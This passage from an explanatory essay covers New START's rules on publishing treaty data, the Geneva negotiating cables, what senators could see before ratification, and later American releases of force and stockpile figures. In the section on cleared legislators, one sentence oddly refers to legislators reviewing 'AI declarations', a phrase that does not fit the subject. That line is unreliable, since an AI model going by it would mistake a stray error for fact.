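Under START I, by contrast, a missile removed from its launcher still counted as being inside it if the missile stayed at the base and no other replaced it, according to the treaty text published by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If the attribution rule gave this type three warheads per missile, the base would have counted as 50 missiles and 150 warheads both before and after 10 May.

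Now suppose that New START inspectors choose this base in June. The briefing tells them that it has 49 deployed missiles with 67 warheads, so they learn the new warhead total about three months before the update is due. They also receive the number of warheads on each missile. They can then make three checks:

- open the empty silo and confirm that it contains no missile
- find the removed missile in the maintenance facility and compare its identifier with the one in the notification
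- choose one of the 49 deployed missiles and count its warheads

The inspectors cannot confirm that the removed missile used to carry three warheads, because the treaty provided for warhead counts only on deployed missiles. They also cannot confirm the total of 67, because they have counted the warheads on one missile and must take the hosts' word for the other 48. If a single missile carried more warheads than declared, the chance of choosing it at random would be one in 49. But if the count on the chosen missile differed from the declared number, it would show that the written declaration was false.

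If the missile then goes to a repair plant, its owner must report the change in the numbers at both places within five days. The missile is still non-deployed, so the three national totals do not change. A team on a Type Two inspection at the plant could read the missile's identifier and confirm that it was the same one that had been at the base.

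## Why did New START keep the site-by-site data from the public?

An inspector who read the missile's identifier at the repair plant could report it to his own government, but Article VII of the treaty barred both governments from publishing it unless the other agreed. Washington also needed Moscow's agreement under that article to publish the number of missiles or warheads at any Russian base. Leaked American cables show that Russia wanted most of these restrictions. The United States itself wanted one of them, which kept warhead numbers secret except for the national totals.

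### What Article VII allowed

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the treaty, including the release rules in paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article VII. They divided the data as follows:

| Data | Who could publish it | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The three national totals, for either side | Either government, without the other's consent | 7 |
| Other data on a government's own forces, such as the missiles and warheads at each base | That government | 5 |
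| Other data obtained from the treaty partner | The receiving government, but only after agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | 5 |
| Coordinates, unique identifiers, site diagrams, and diagrams of coastlines and waters | Either government, but only after agreement in the BCC | 6 |

The country with the invented ICBM base could publish the number of missiles and warheads there, 50 and 70, at any time. Its treaty partner had the same two figures in the database but could publish only the national totals of 110, 250 and 130. Neither could publish the coordinates of the silos. Paragraph 6 makes no exception for a government's own forces, so it seems to have stopped the United States from releasing even the coordinates it had given Russia for American silos.

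Under Article VII, the three totals "may be released to the public", but neither government was required to publish anything, so either could have withheld the totals too.

START I required the two governments only to consult each other about releasing later data. New START required them to agree, so either government could keep its base figures from the public for the life of the treaty by withholding consent.

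The restrictions also took effect before the permission to publish the totals. According to the U.S. Department of State, the two sides provisionally applied paragraphs 1 to 6 from the day they signed the treaty, but not paragraph 7. This order made some practical sense because the site diagrams were due months before the first full set of data.

The department's analysis for the Senate describes each of these rules but gives no reason for any of them. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, nevertheless pointed to that analysis when senators asked for the negotiating record. The Washington Examiner's *New START Chief Negotiator* quotes her as saying that the analysis, the administration's testimony and its answers to a thousand written questions together gave "the complete picture of the negotiations".

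### What the negotiators wanted

The reasons appear in secret cables that the American delegation in Geneva sent to Washington. Some of these cables later leaked, and the PIR Center (2021), a Russian research organisation, drew on leaked cables to reconstruct the talks. The cables record Russia's arguments only as American note-takers understood them. The two that discuss public release were written in November 2009, about five months before the presidents signed the treaty, and do not show how the two sides settled the final wording.

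U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009) covers a meeting on 29 October about the draft article on data, then Article VIII. Ambassador Ries, speaking for the United States, wanted to stay close to START I's practice, except that the two governments would release only totals for warheads, every six months.

Ries then said the basic difference was that the American draft allowed the governments to release data unless it fell under a specific exception, while the Russian draft barred them from releasing any "unless otherwise agreed". She called the Russian rule a strong prohibition.

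Her Russian counterpart, Koshelev, replied that Russian law classified all information related to START, with some exceptions. He added that Russia had never published the six-monthly reports under the Moscow Treaty. He thought the United States could release information about its own forces, but that Russia was in a different position. Ries promised to consider how to address his concerns.

Russian law cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia had accepted START I rules for fifteen years that let the United States publish Russian base figures. Russia may have disliked those rules, and the new treaty gave it a chance to change them. Kristensen wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in 2011 that he had heard Russian objections were the reason the State Department gave out the START I data on request instead of publishing it.

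The two sides returned to the subject on 20 November. According to U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), Ries offered new wording that would allow a release of data when the treaty entered into force and further releases after that. Under this wording, the two sides would need to agree on releases, and certain sensitive data would be protected.

Koshelev preferred to leave the matter to the first session of the BCC. His colleague Admiral Kuznetsov thought it too early to decide what to publish, because the two sides had not yet decided what data to exchange. That order was reasonable, but because publication required consent, postponing the decision had the same effect as refusing.

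The Americans objected to both parts of this. One of them, Dean, said the key difference was that the United States wanted a right to release information, while Russia wanted each release to require consent. Another, Zdravecky, argued that the article should tell outside observers what they could expect to see and what was too sensitive to publish. Koshelev answered that the treaty's only firm requirement was for each side to report that it had met the limits within seven years. Taylor, another American, pointed out that the parties had regularly reported their progress towards the limits under both START I and the Moscow Treaty.

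Ries said at this meeting that the two governments should release only total numbers of warheads, and that they should not release "all other data" unless they agreed to. She may have meant all other data on warheads, or everything else in the database. The second reading would mean that Washington had already given up most of its October position. The first seems more likely, since her colleagues were still arguing for a right to release information.

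The final text gave each side part of what it wanted. The United States could publish three totals for Russia's forces without Russia's consent, which Koshelev's approach would not have guaranteed. Russia could veto the release of any other figure about its forces. The cables do not show who proposed the sentence that let each side publish its own data, but it is consistent with Koshelev's remark that Washington was free to publish its data and Moscow was not.

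The outcome largely supports Kristensen (2012), who wrote that the United States had accepted a Russian demand to stop releasing Russia's data. He was not at the talks, but the October cable describes much the same demand.

Podvig had reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from the treaty text alone. He thought the consent rule was meant to stop the United States from publishing what it learned about Russian forces, and he expected Moscow to refuse any request. American officials told him instead that the two sides had agreed on secrecy. Both accounts can be partly true, because Washington yielded to Moscow on missiles, launchers and bombers but had wanted to withhold detailed warhead numbers from the start.

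### Were real warhead numbers too sensitive?

A participant confirmed this explanation for warheads. On 20 November, Ries told the Russians that the new treaty went further than START I because it would also cover nuclear warheads. She called the warhead information highly sensitive and wanted the text to limit public releases to total numbers.

START I's attributed figures did not show how many warheads were actually on the missiles, but New START's figures did. Anyone who saw that the invented ICBM base had 70 warheads on its 50 missiles, and knew that each missile could carry three, could work out that the base had room for another 80.

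The cables do not record what harm Ries expected from publication. A plausible inference is that both governments wanted to hide this spare capacity from third countries, along with differences between bases that would matter to someone planning an attack. They could not have been hiding the figures from each other, because each received the other's warhead total for every base.

This explanation also applies only to warheads. It gives no reason to withhold the number of missiles, launchers or bombers at a base, which the American proposal of 29 October would have kept public.

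### Was Russia protecting a smaller, partly mobile force?

In the last years of START I, Russia declared about a third fewer delivery vehicles than the United States, and it kept some of its missiles on trucks that could leave their bases. A country with fewer missiles has more to lose if an enemy finds and destroys some of them, so it might reasonably want to publish less.

Moscow was sensitive about its mobile missiles. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-I)* (2009) contains a paper of 1 June 2009 in which Russia argued that the new treaty should place no special limits on mobile ICBMs. Russia also wanted to settle by December the question of the American monitors who checked production of these missiles at the gates of the Votkinsk factory. But the paper did not mention public release, and Koshelev did not use mobile missiles as an argument in either meeting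 on that subject. The link between these missiles and the release rules is therefore an inference.

There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. Under START I, the public could see how many mobile SS-25s were at each Russian base, and Russia kept them in service throughout. The number of missiles at a base does not show where a missile truck is on a given day. Keeping the data from the public also could not protect Russian missiles from the United States, which had the coordinates of their bases in the database. At most, it could have kept the figures from countries that gathered less intelligence of their own.

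### Was secrecy the price of verification?

Another possibility is that Russia accepted closer checks in return for keeping the results private. American negotiators did ask for a lot of information. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009) describes a meeting on 23 October about the contents of the database, where Trout, for the United States, wanted each side to list the number of warheads on every launcher. For submarines, this meant listing the warheads on each missile, boat by boat, under invented names such as "Alpha".

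The Russian generals, Orlov and Poznihir, had planned to give only a total for each base. They doubted that a list updated every six months would be much use, since it would be out of date by the time inspectors arrived. Trout said the list would help inspectors prepare, and that both governments would need more confidence in each other's numbers if they later agreed to deeper cuts. He also told the Russians they would gain more from the list, because only the United States was changing the number of warheads on its missiles.

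Trout was therefore offering Russia more detail about American warheads in the same week that Ries proposed giving the public only a total. His delegation evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

The final treaty compromised on this point too. The database listed warheads only by base, as Russia had wanted, and the two sides sent no notifications about warhead numbers between the six-monthly updates, as Trout had proposed. For bombers, the Americans had suggested counting the weapons in storage areas that served an air base. The Russians objected, and Poznihir offered to count one warhead for each bomber, which became the treaty's rule.

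Russia also accepted some measures it had resisted. In its June paper, Russia called an exchange of telemetry inappropriate, but the treaty provided for one. On 29 October Kuznetsov refused to include unique identifiers in the article on national technical means and spoke as if the two sides might not adopt them at all. The treaty required them on every missile and bomber, and paragraph 6 kept them from the public. The promise of confidentiality may have made the identifiers more acceptable.

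But none of these cables shows a negotiator offering one in exchange for the other. Different working groups discussed the database and the release rules, and Koshelev gave Russian law as the reason for secrecy. The claim that secrecy was traded for verification is therefore also an inference, with some support for the identifiers and little for the base figures.

Gottemoeller's testimony leaves open whether the restriction on public release was a concession. The Moscow Times' *US Denies Secret Russian Deal on New START* quotes her telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there had been no "backroom deals" on missile defence or any other issue. A concession on public release would not have been a backroom deal, because anyone could read the result in the treaty.

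### What the critics said, and what the governments gained

The criticism began as soon as the two governments exchanged their first data in 2011. An American official told Kristensen that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release". The official thought some very general numbers might become public, but not for at least six months, if at all. Kristensen recalled that Gottemoeller had promised the governments would publish the total number of warheads on each side's missiles.

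The treaty did not require this wait. Paragraph 7 allowed the United States to publish the totals as soon as it had them, and paragraph 5 allowed it to publish nearly everything about its own forces. Podvig therefore directed most of his anger at the American government. He had expected Russia to be secretive, but he called the American decision scandalous. He also found it hard to see why the United States should hide from its own citizens figures it had already sent to Russia.

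In May 2011 three former American officials joined the campaign: Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator of START I; Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union; and William Perry, a former secretary of defense. They signed a letter with Kristensen and Charles Ferguson, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, and sent it to both Gottemoeller and the Russian ambassador in Washington, Sergey Kislyak (Kristensen 2011).

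The letter's signatories asked both governments to keep publishing the numbers and locations of delivery vehicles and warheads, as they had under START I. They argued mainly that publication had reassured other countries and helped to counter rumours, and that it would be harder to bring other nuclear powers into arms control if the two largest became more secretive.

Some evidence supported the first argument. In 2009, analysts could use START I's figures for each base to see withdrawals of Russian missiles that did not show in the national totals. Under New START's consent rule, outsiders could learn of such a change only from Russia or from their own research. The second argument was a prediction about how governments such as China's would behave, which the letter could not prove.

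The main reply to the critics is that the treaty was meant to inform the two governments, and it did this better than START I. Kristensen accepted that the exchange would make the United States and Russia more open with each other. Each government now received the actual number of warheads at each of the other's bases and an identifier for every missile and bomber. The public figures under START I were detailed but, by Podvig's estimates, well above the number of warheads actually deployed. Even the single warhead total published under New START was more accurate, except for bombers.

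Podvig thought that governments should publish the data, like their budgets, so that the public could hold them to account, even if few people read it closely. A defender of the new rules could argue that voters need only the totals, because their elected representatives can ask to see the rest, but Podvig did not trust legislators to hold governments to account alone.

The reply is convincing for warheads, because neither government had published actual warhead numbers for each base before, and both might have refused to exchange them if they had expected them to be published. The reply is much weaker for missiles, launchers and bombers. START I had combined detailed exchanges with public base figures for fifteen years, and in October 2009 the Americans proposed to continue this while keeping the new warhead numbers confidential.

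Coordinates and identifiers caused less dispute. Podvig was willing to keep them confidential, as START I had kept coordinates. He wanted the United States to publish the totals for both countries and the rest of its own data, which the treaty allowed without Russia's consent. By 2012 the State Department was releasing detailed figures for American forces, and Kristensen was calling on Russia to do the same.

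## What could legislators see before they voted on New START?

US senators could not check New START's detailed data on behalf of a public that saw only totals, because when they voted on 22 December 2010 the two sides had not yet exchanged their first databases. The last Russian base figures that senators could have seen were START I's, from July 2009.

Senators therefore had to judge the rules by asking what Russia would have to disclose, whether American intelligence agencies could detect cheating, and how much any cheating would matter. They could answer the first question from published documents, but the answers to the other two depended partly on secret intelligence.

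### The public documents and the closed hearings

President Obama sent the treaty to the Senate on 13 May 2010. The White House's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) contained the treaty, its Protocol and three annexes, the State Department's article-by-article analysis, and three non-binding statements that the two governments had made separately. The Senate had the package printed, so outside experts could study the same inspection rules as senators.

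The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), lists 12 hearings on the treaty, ten of them open. In the first closed hearing, on 8 June, Gottemoeller and the Defense Department's representative at the talks described the negotiations. In the second, on 14 July, intelligence officials discussed how they would monitor Russia. The committee had also attended five closed briefings in 2009, during the talks.

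The Armed Services Committee held five hearings and three closed briefings. The leaders of the Intelligence Committee, Dianne Feinstein and Christopher Bond, gave their views in classified letters.

| Material | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Treaty, Protocol, annexes and article-by-article analysis | Everyone |
| Ten hearings of the Foreign Relations Committee | Everyone |
| Ten-year plan for American nuclear weapons | Congress; the public received a fact sheet |
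| Letters from the Intelligence Committee's leaders | All senators, in a secure office |
| Intelligence estimate | The Armed Services Committee discussed it in a closed briefing |
| Summary of the talks on missile defence | Members of the Foreign Relations Committee and cleared staff |

### Could American agencies catch a violation?

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, wrote that the estimate his committee discussed on 14 July was about whether the United States could verify New START. The Congressional Research Service instead describes an estimate of Russia's future forces and a separate report on verification. There were probably at least two documents, since seven Republican senators had asked in June for both the estimate and a State Department assessment of verification.

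The public learned only what officials chose to say about these judgements. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee that Russia could not cheat enough to matter militarily, partly because American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. That is a good reason to worry less about cheating, but readers could not tell from it how likely the agencies were to detect cheating.

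Five Republicans on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe) wrote in the minority views printed with the committee's report that Gates had admitted the ability to monitor the treaty would decline over time. Satellites could not check New START's warhead numbers, and the senators argued that START I's warhead limit had been easier to verify because its attribution rule let analysts work out the total from the missiles that satellites could count.

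The five senators calculated that ten Type One inspections a year would cover only 2 to 3 percent of Russia's missiles. Anyone could test this claim against the Congressional Research Service's estimate that Russia had 543 land- and sea-based missile launchers in 2010. If each held a missile, ten missiles would be just under 2 percent of the total, and the share would rise as Russia reduced its force. The senators' figure was about right, but even a small random sample has a good chance of exposing widespread cheating within a few years.

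They also compared the roughly 600 inspections the United States had carried out under START I with the 180 that New START would allow over ten years. This comparison was less fair, because New START combined inspections that START I had kept separate.

The committee's majority replied that Russia would struggle to keep extra missiles away from inspectors for long. Missiles need maintenance and their crews need training, and inspectors who recorded identifiers over several visits would notice if some missiles were rarely at their base. Outside experts could follow this argument too, because it relied on the published rules, but they could not judge how well American satellites would find what the inspectors missed.

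### The dispute over the negotiating record

Several members of the Foreign Relations Committee also wanted the full negotiating record, including every draft, memorandum and meeting note, and all correspondence between the two delegations. Their main concern was whether the treaty could restrict American missile defences. On 29 June, seven Republican members complained to the committee's chairman, John Kerry, that they had still not received the record.

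The administration refused to provide the negotiating record. On 3 August the State Department instead gave the committee a classified summary of the talks on missile defence from April 2009 to March 2010, including Russia's proposals and the American replies.

The committee's majority accepted this, noting that the Senate had not reviewed the negotiating record for START I or for START II, a 1993 successor that never entered into force. The recent exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the Senate considered in 1988, while the Reagan administration was arguing with some senators about the meaning of an older missile defence treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had suggested that officials' explanations to the Senate did not settle what a treaty meant.

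If that was true, senators could not rely on what officials told them about the INF Treaty either, so several demanded the negotiating record. Secretary of State George Shultz let them see papers the two sides had exchanged and records of their meetings. He withheld internal American papers, arguing that they could not show what both countries had intended.

The Senate then adopted a version of a condition proposed by Senator Joe Biden. The condition tied the American interpretation of a treaty to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at ratification. Official explanations to the Senate would therefore count for more than anything in the negotiators' files. The 1988 committee also warned, and the majority in 2010 still agreed, that if senators routinely read those files, negotiators would speak less frankly and senators would have to work through a mass of papers with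 no formal standing.

The 1988 case partly supports both sides. It shows that an administration could share much of the record when it wanted to. But senators had needed the INF record because officials had cast doubt on their own explanations, while in 2010 the administration was asking the Senate to rely on its explanations. Still, the minority reasonably argued that if the record supported the administration's account of missile defence, showing it to senators would have settled many of their concerns quickly.

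The senators had asked for documents like the leaked cables, which record meetings where Ries and Koshelev discussed public release. They could not have learned from a summary confined to missile defence that Russia wanted to bar any release without consent. They may have heard about it in the closed briefings of 4 November and 3 December 2009, each held within two weeks of one of those meetings.

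The five Republicans also complained that only two of the 22 witnesses had opposed the treaty, and that the administration did not properly answer any of the senators' written questions until its last witness had testified. They wanted to see the analysis that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had given the Defense Department. Senators could ask for secret documents, but the administration largely decided which ones they received and when.

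Two of the seven Republicans who signed the June letter, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, voted for the treaty without the record, and the other five voted against it. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, who also voted against it, said that nobody could fully consider the treaty without the record, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). He was also worried about the future of the missiles based in his state.

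### What the Senate secured for later years

The resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate gave its consent, contained 14 conditions that bound the president. It also contained declarations, which only expressed what the Senate intended or expected. Several of these provisions required or requested information:

| What senators would receive | When | Could it be classified? |
|---|---|---|
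| Report on both sides' reductions and on Russian compliance | By 31 January each year, from 2012 | Not specified |
| Certification that the United States could monitor Russian compliance | Before entry into force, then every year | Not specified |
| Report on how satellites and other national technical means would be used | With each certification after the first | Yes, in whole |
| Report on long-range conventional weapons | Before entry into force | Yes, in an annex |
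| Briefings on compliance | At least four times a year, under a declaration | Not specified |

The January report went to the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. The president had to certify in the report that Russia was complying or explain in detail how it was not. He also had to assess whether either side was encrypting telemetry from its missile tests and whether an imbalance between the two forces endangered the United States. At least one of these reports is public. It covers 2024 and cites the Senate's condition as the reason for reporting (State Department, 2025).

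The president also had a separate duty to make a certification on monitoring. Obama first did so on 2 February 2011, three days before the treaty entered into force, in the White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011). The later reports on monitoring were more likely to contain secrets because they had to explain how the agencies would collect and analyse intelligence on Russia.

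Senators on both sides of the debate had wanted regular reports. Levin, who supported the treaty, asked for an assessment of the inspection rules every year for the first five years. John McCain, the senior Republican on Levin's committee, asked for an annual statement of how confident the government was that Russia was complying. The resolution largely met both requests, but McCain voted against the treaty.

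None of the conditions required the president to give senators the database. Article VII restricted only its publication, so he could presumably show it to senators with security clearances. But the resolution entitled them only to details of reductions and the executive's judgement on compliance. A senator who wanted to know how many warheads were at a particular Russian base would have had to ask the executive for the number.

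### What Russian legislators could see

President Medvedev submitted the treaty to the Russian parliament on 28 May 2010. The foreign affairs committee of the Duma, the lower house, supported it at first. In November its chairman, Konstantin Kosachev, said the committee would reconsider, partly because of the conditions in the US Senate committee's draft resolution. Russian legislators could respond to those conditions because the draft was public. They could also read the State Department's analysis and the minority's criticisms, which were public too.

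According to the Congressional Research Service, the Duma reportedly received the Senate's final documents on 23 December and held its first vote the next day. It gave final approval on 25 January 2011, by 350 votes to 96 with one abstention. The Council for a Livable World, an American advocacy group, counts 56 votes against. The upper house, the Federation Council, approved the treaty unanimously on 26 January.

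Russia's ratification law called for funding to modernise the country's nuclear forces and repeated that Russia could withdraw if American missile defences undermined its deterrent. The two legislatures disagreed about new kinds of strategic weapons. The Russian law called for the two governments to agree in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) on how to count such weapons before either side deployed them. The Senate's resolution stated that future long-range non-nuclear systems that did not meet the treaty's definitions would not be subject to it.

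The Congressional Research Service's account of Russian ratification covers the votes and the law but not secret briefings, so it does not show whether Duma members saw intelligence like that shown to senators. Koshelev said in Geneva that Russian law classified START information, with some exceptions, but he was talking about publication, and a government can show legislators documents that it keeps from the public.

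### Can cleared legislators replace outside experts?

Unlike outside experts, senators could question intelligence officers in private and make their consent conditional on regular reports. The administration had a strong reason to answer them, since the treaty needed a two-thirds majority. This pressure worked to some extent, because senators received a classified summary of the missile defence talks but not the full record.

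But senators have many other duties, and few could spend weeks comparing missile figures. Podvig and his readers did this with START I's data and corrected each other's mistakes in public. A senator who found something odd in a classified report could not show it to an analyst like Podvig. Cleared staff and the intelligence agencies could help, but the agencies work for the same president who certifies compliance.

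Secrecy also made it harder for people to judge their senators. Voters could see that Feinstein voted for the treaty and that Bond was absent, but not what either had written about Russian compliance. Cleared legislators who reviewed AI declarations would also have difficulty explaining their votes.

Closed hearings could not reassure other governments either. Kristensen and a group of former officials argued in 2011 that publishing the START figures had reassured those governments. A Chinese or German official could read the Senate's resolution, but it did not give the number of missiles at any Russian base.

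## What did the United States publish about its own forces, and did others follow?

From late 2011 to 2022, the State Department published detailed New START data on American forces, including how many missiles the United States kept at its own bases, as Article VII allowed. The government also declassified the total number of warheads in its stockpile, which New START did not require it to disclose. Supporters hoped that both disclosures would persuade other nuclear powers to publish more.

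### Treaty data by weapon type and base

The first joint U.S. and Russian totals came out in June 2011, and the U.S. Department of State published the next ones on 25 October. By 12 December it had also released the full unclassified American data for the same date as the October totals. Kristensen (2011) highly praised the Obama administration for this and wrote that Russia was now under pressure to do the same.

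The detailed figures came out later than the joint totals. The U.S. Department of State released the detailed figures for 1 March 2012 on 1 June, three months later, the same wait as under START I. From 2013 the wait was closer to four months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradual Drawdown of Strategic Nuclear Arsenal Continues* (2013) dates the release of the joint totals for 1 March 2013 to 3 April, but the Department of State dated its detailed table 1 July. The gap between the two releases was similar in 2017, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Latest New START Release Breaks Down ICBM, SLBM, Bomber Types* (2017).

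The table below compares three of these releases. The first column comes from the U.S. Department of State's fact sheet of 30 November 2012, and the last from its fact sheet for March 2019. The middle column comes from Kristensen (2018), *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, except for the number of ICBM launchers, which is the total of 800 minus the submarine tubes and bombers.

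| American forces | 1 September 2012 | 1 September 2017 | 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs | 449 | 399 | 398 |
| ICBM launchers, loaded and empty | 557 | 454 | 454 |
| Deployed SLBMs | 239 | 212 | 209 |
| SLBM launchers, loaded and empty | 336 | 280 | 280 |
| Deployed heavy bombers | 118 | 49 | 49 |
| Heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 141 | 66 | 66 |
| **Deployed delivery vehicles** | **806** | **660** | **656** |
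| **All launchers and bombers** | **1,034** | **800** | **800** |

The department's own tables gave more detail. For example, they listed the B-2A and B-52H separately and included missiles in storage and launchers used for tests. The 2012 table included 58 Peacekeeper missiles, which the Air Force had retired by 2005 but not destroyed.

These tables did not list any bases. In a footnote, the department offered "the complete unclassified data" on request, much as it had done with START I's Memorandum of Understanding, and Kristensen posted the full set online. *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* (Kristensen, 2012), which analyzes the September 2012 data, gives 103 deployed missiles for the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia. The other 136 must have belonged to submarines based at Bangor, Washington.

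The figures for a base could mislead a reader who did not know the counting rules. In September 2012, the data listed 30 B-52G bombers as deployed at Minot in North Dakota. The Air Force had retired them and was storing them in Arizona, but the treaty allowed bombers to count as deployed only at certain bases, so the Air Force recorded them as based at Minot and visiting Arizona. These stored bombers made up about a quarter of the 118 listed as deployed.

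The United States stopped releasing its data in this form after 2022, but it voluntarily published its totals in May 2023, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Pressing Russia, US Shares Nuclear Warhead Data Under Treaty* (2023).

### The submarine tubes closed in 2017

The extra detail in the September 2017 release was useful because the joint totals, published that October, did not show which weapons the United States had cut to meet New START's limits. *New START Data* (Kristensen 2017) noted at the time that the totals showed the country had already met those limits, four months before the deadline. It had exactly 800 launchers and bombers.

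The detailed data followed in January. In March 2017, American submarines had 300 launch tubes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nine of the 14 submarines seemed to have gone from 24 working tubes to 20. By September the Navy had deactivated four tubes on each of the other five, two of which were in dry dock for refuelling, and the total had fallen to 280.

The Navy deactivated 56 submarine missile tubes in all, starting only after September 2016, more than five years into the treaty. The number of missiles on submarines hardly changed over the following year. It was 209 in September 2016, 220 in March 2017 and 212 in September 2017, and the small changes probably reflected which submarines were loading or unloading on the day of the count.

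The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, finishing in early 2017. It also moved the missiles from 50 silos into storage but kept the silos ready for reloading. Kristensen concluded that the ICBM force was still as large as when the two presidents signed the treaty. A reader who saw only the drop to 660 deployed delivery vehicles could easily have thought that the United States had given up more than it had.

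The October totals also showed that Russia had cut its deployed warheads by 235 in a year, to 1,561. Russia published no table showing where those warheads had been.

### How warhead numbers became easier to work out

For warheads, the American tables gave only the national total, as Ambassador Ries had wanted in 2009.

In the early years, analysts had to estimate how the total was divided among bombers, ICBMs and submarines. Kristensen subtracted 118 warheads for the bombers from the 1,722 declared for September 2012. He thought the ICBMs carried between 450 and 500, because the Air Force was still reducing them to one warhead each. That left between 1,104 and 1,154 for the submarines.

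By September 2017 the uncertainty had gone, because each of the 399 deployed ICBMs carried one warhead. Subtracting those warheads and the 49 counted for deployed bombers from the total of 1,393 leaves 945 warheads on 212 submarine missiles, which is the number Kristensen gives. If the ICBMs still carried one warhead each in March 2019, the same calculation gives 918 warheads on 209 submarine missiles, or about 4.4 per missile.

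Kristensen also estimated that the 240 missiles the Navy could deploy had room for nearly 2,000 warheads, which anyone could now compare with the number they actually carried. The government had left the breakdown out of its tables, but outsiders could work it out because the government had simplified its forces.

### The total stockpile

The second disclosure covered warheads that New START did not count. In December 1993 the Energy Department published the size of the U.S. stockpile for each year up to 1961. Later totals stayed secret until 3 May 2010, when the U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) gave the number for every year from 1962 to 2009. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and stood at 5,113 on 30 September 2009.

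Officials explained the decision to reporters the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), they wanted to support efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and to prepare for a later treaty covering all warheads, including those in storage and Russia's short-range weapons. One official called the release "a model that we hope that others will follow" (hesitations omitted). The United States had not given Russia the figures beforehand.

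The officials still would not say which types of warhead were in the stockpile, how many were ready for use, or how many were in Europe. They described the retired warheads waiting for dismantlement only as "several thousand".

Later releases make it possible to estimate how many retired warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 2009. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, reported in *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) that about 2,000 were waiting in 2023. Between 2009 and 2023, the United States dismantled 3,340 warheads, while the stockpile shrank by 1,365. If nearly all of those 1,365 joined the queue for dismantlement, the queue must have held about 4,000 warheads in 2009.

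The United States did not publish the size of its stockpile regularly after the 2010 announcement. The figure is classified as Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite the name, and the Energy and Defense departments must both agree before anyone can release it. The Pentagon refused requests for newer figures, and the Federation of American Scientists petitioned for them. The government released four more years of data in April 2014. In 2015 the Energy Department declined to declassify all future totals in advance and said it would consider each year separately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified*.

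| Released | Newest figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2010 | 5,113 | 30 September 2009 |
| 29 April 2014 | 4,804 | September 2013 |
| 2018 | 3,822 | September 2017 |
| October 2021 | 3,750 | September 2020 |
| July 2024 | 3,748 | September 2023 |

The 2014 figure comes from the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014). Updates between 2014 and 2018 extended the published record to 2016. The Trump administration made the 2018 release, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, so administrations of both parties disclosed stockpile information.

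The same administration then refused to release the next three figures. In April 2019 the Pentagon objected to publishing the total for 2018, though the Energy Department did not, the Federation of American Scientists reported. When the administration refused to release the 2020 figure, it said only that the information "cannot be declassified at this time", as quoted in the Federation's *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*. According to The Washington Times (2021), the reason was to protect efforts to deter other nuclear powers.

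The Biden administration published all three in October 2021, in NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). Bugos (2021) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, calling the release "an act of good faith". But the administration soon began withholding numbers too. In August 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only the percentage by which the stockpile had shrunk since 1967. The government rejected two requests for the missing numbers in 2023, then published them in July 2024.

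The United States seems to have published no official figure since January 2025. In February 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues were still using their own estimate of about 3,700 warheads in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*.

### Why the stockpile and treaty totals differ

In September 2017 the United States had 3,822 warheads in its stockpile, and 1,393 counted under New START. The stockpile number was larger because it included stored warheads, which New START left out. Some of these were in bunkers near air bases, and others had some parts removed and were kept in depots.

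Taking the 49 bombers out of the treaty count leaves 1,344 warheads on missiles. Of the other 2,478 in the stockpile, Kristensen estimated that nearly 1,000 were bombs and cruise missiles for the bombers. A couple of hundred more were short-range weapons, according to Geller (2021), in *Why Did US Declassify Size of Its Nuclear Stockpile?*. That leaves roughly 1,300, mostly spares and warheads in reserve. Neither the treaty count nor the stockpile figure included retired warheads.

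Under START I, by contrast, the treaty count was higher than the actual stockpile. The treaty's attribution rule gave the United States 5,576 warheads in January 2009, but the whole stockpile had held only 5,273 the previous September, including short-range weapons that START I did not cover. Nobody could have made this comparison publicly before the 2010 release.

### What other governments published

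In May 2010, Andrei Nesterenko, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, said that once New START was in force, Russia would be able to consider releasing the total numbers of its deployed delivery vehicles and warheads. Kristensen wanted a much bigger promise, that Russia would match the American tables.

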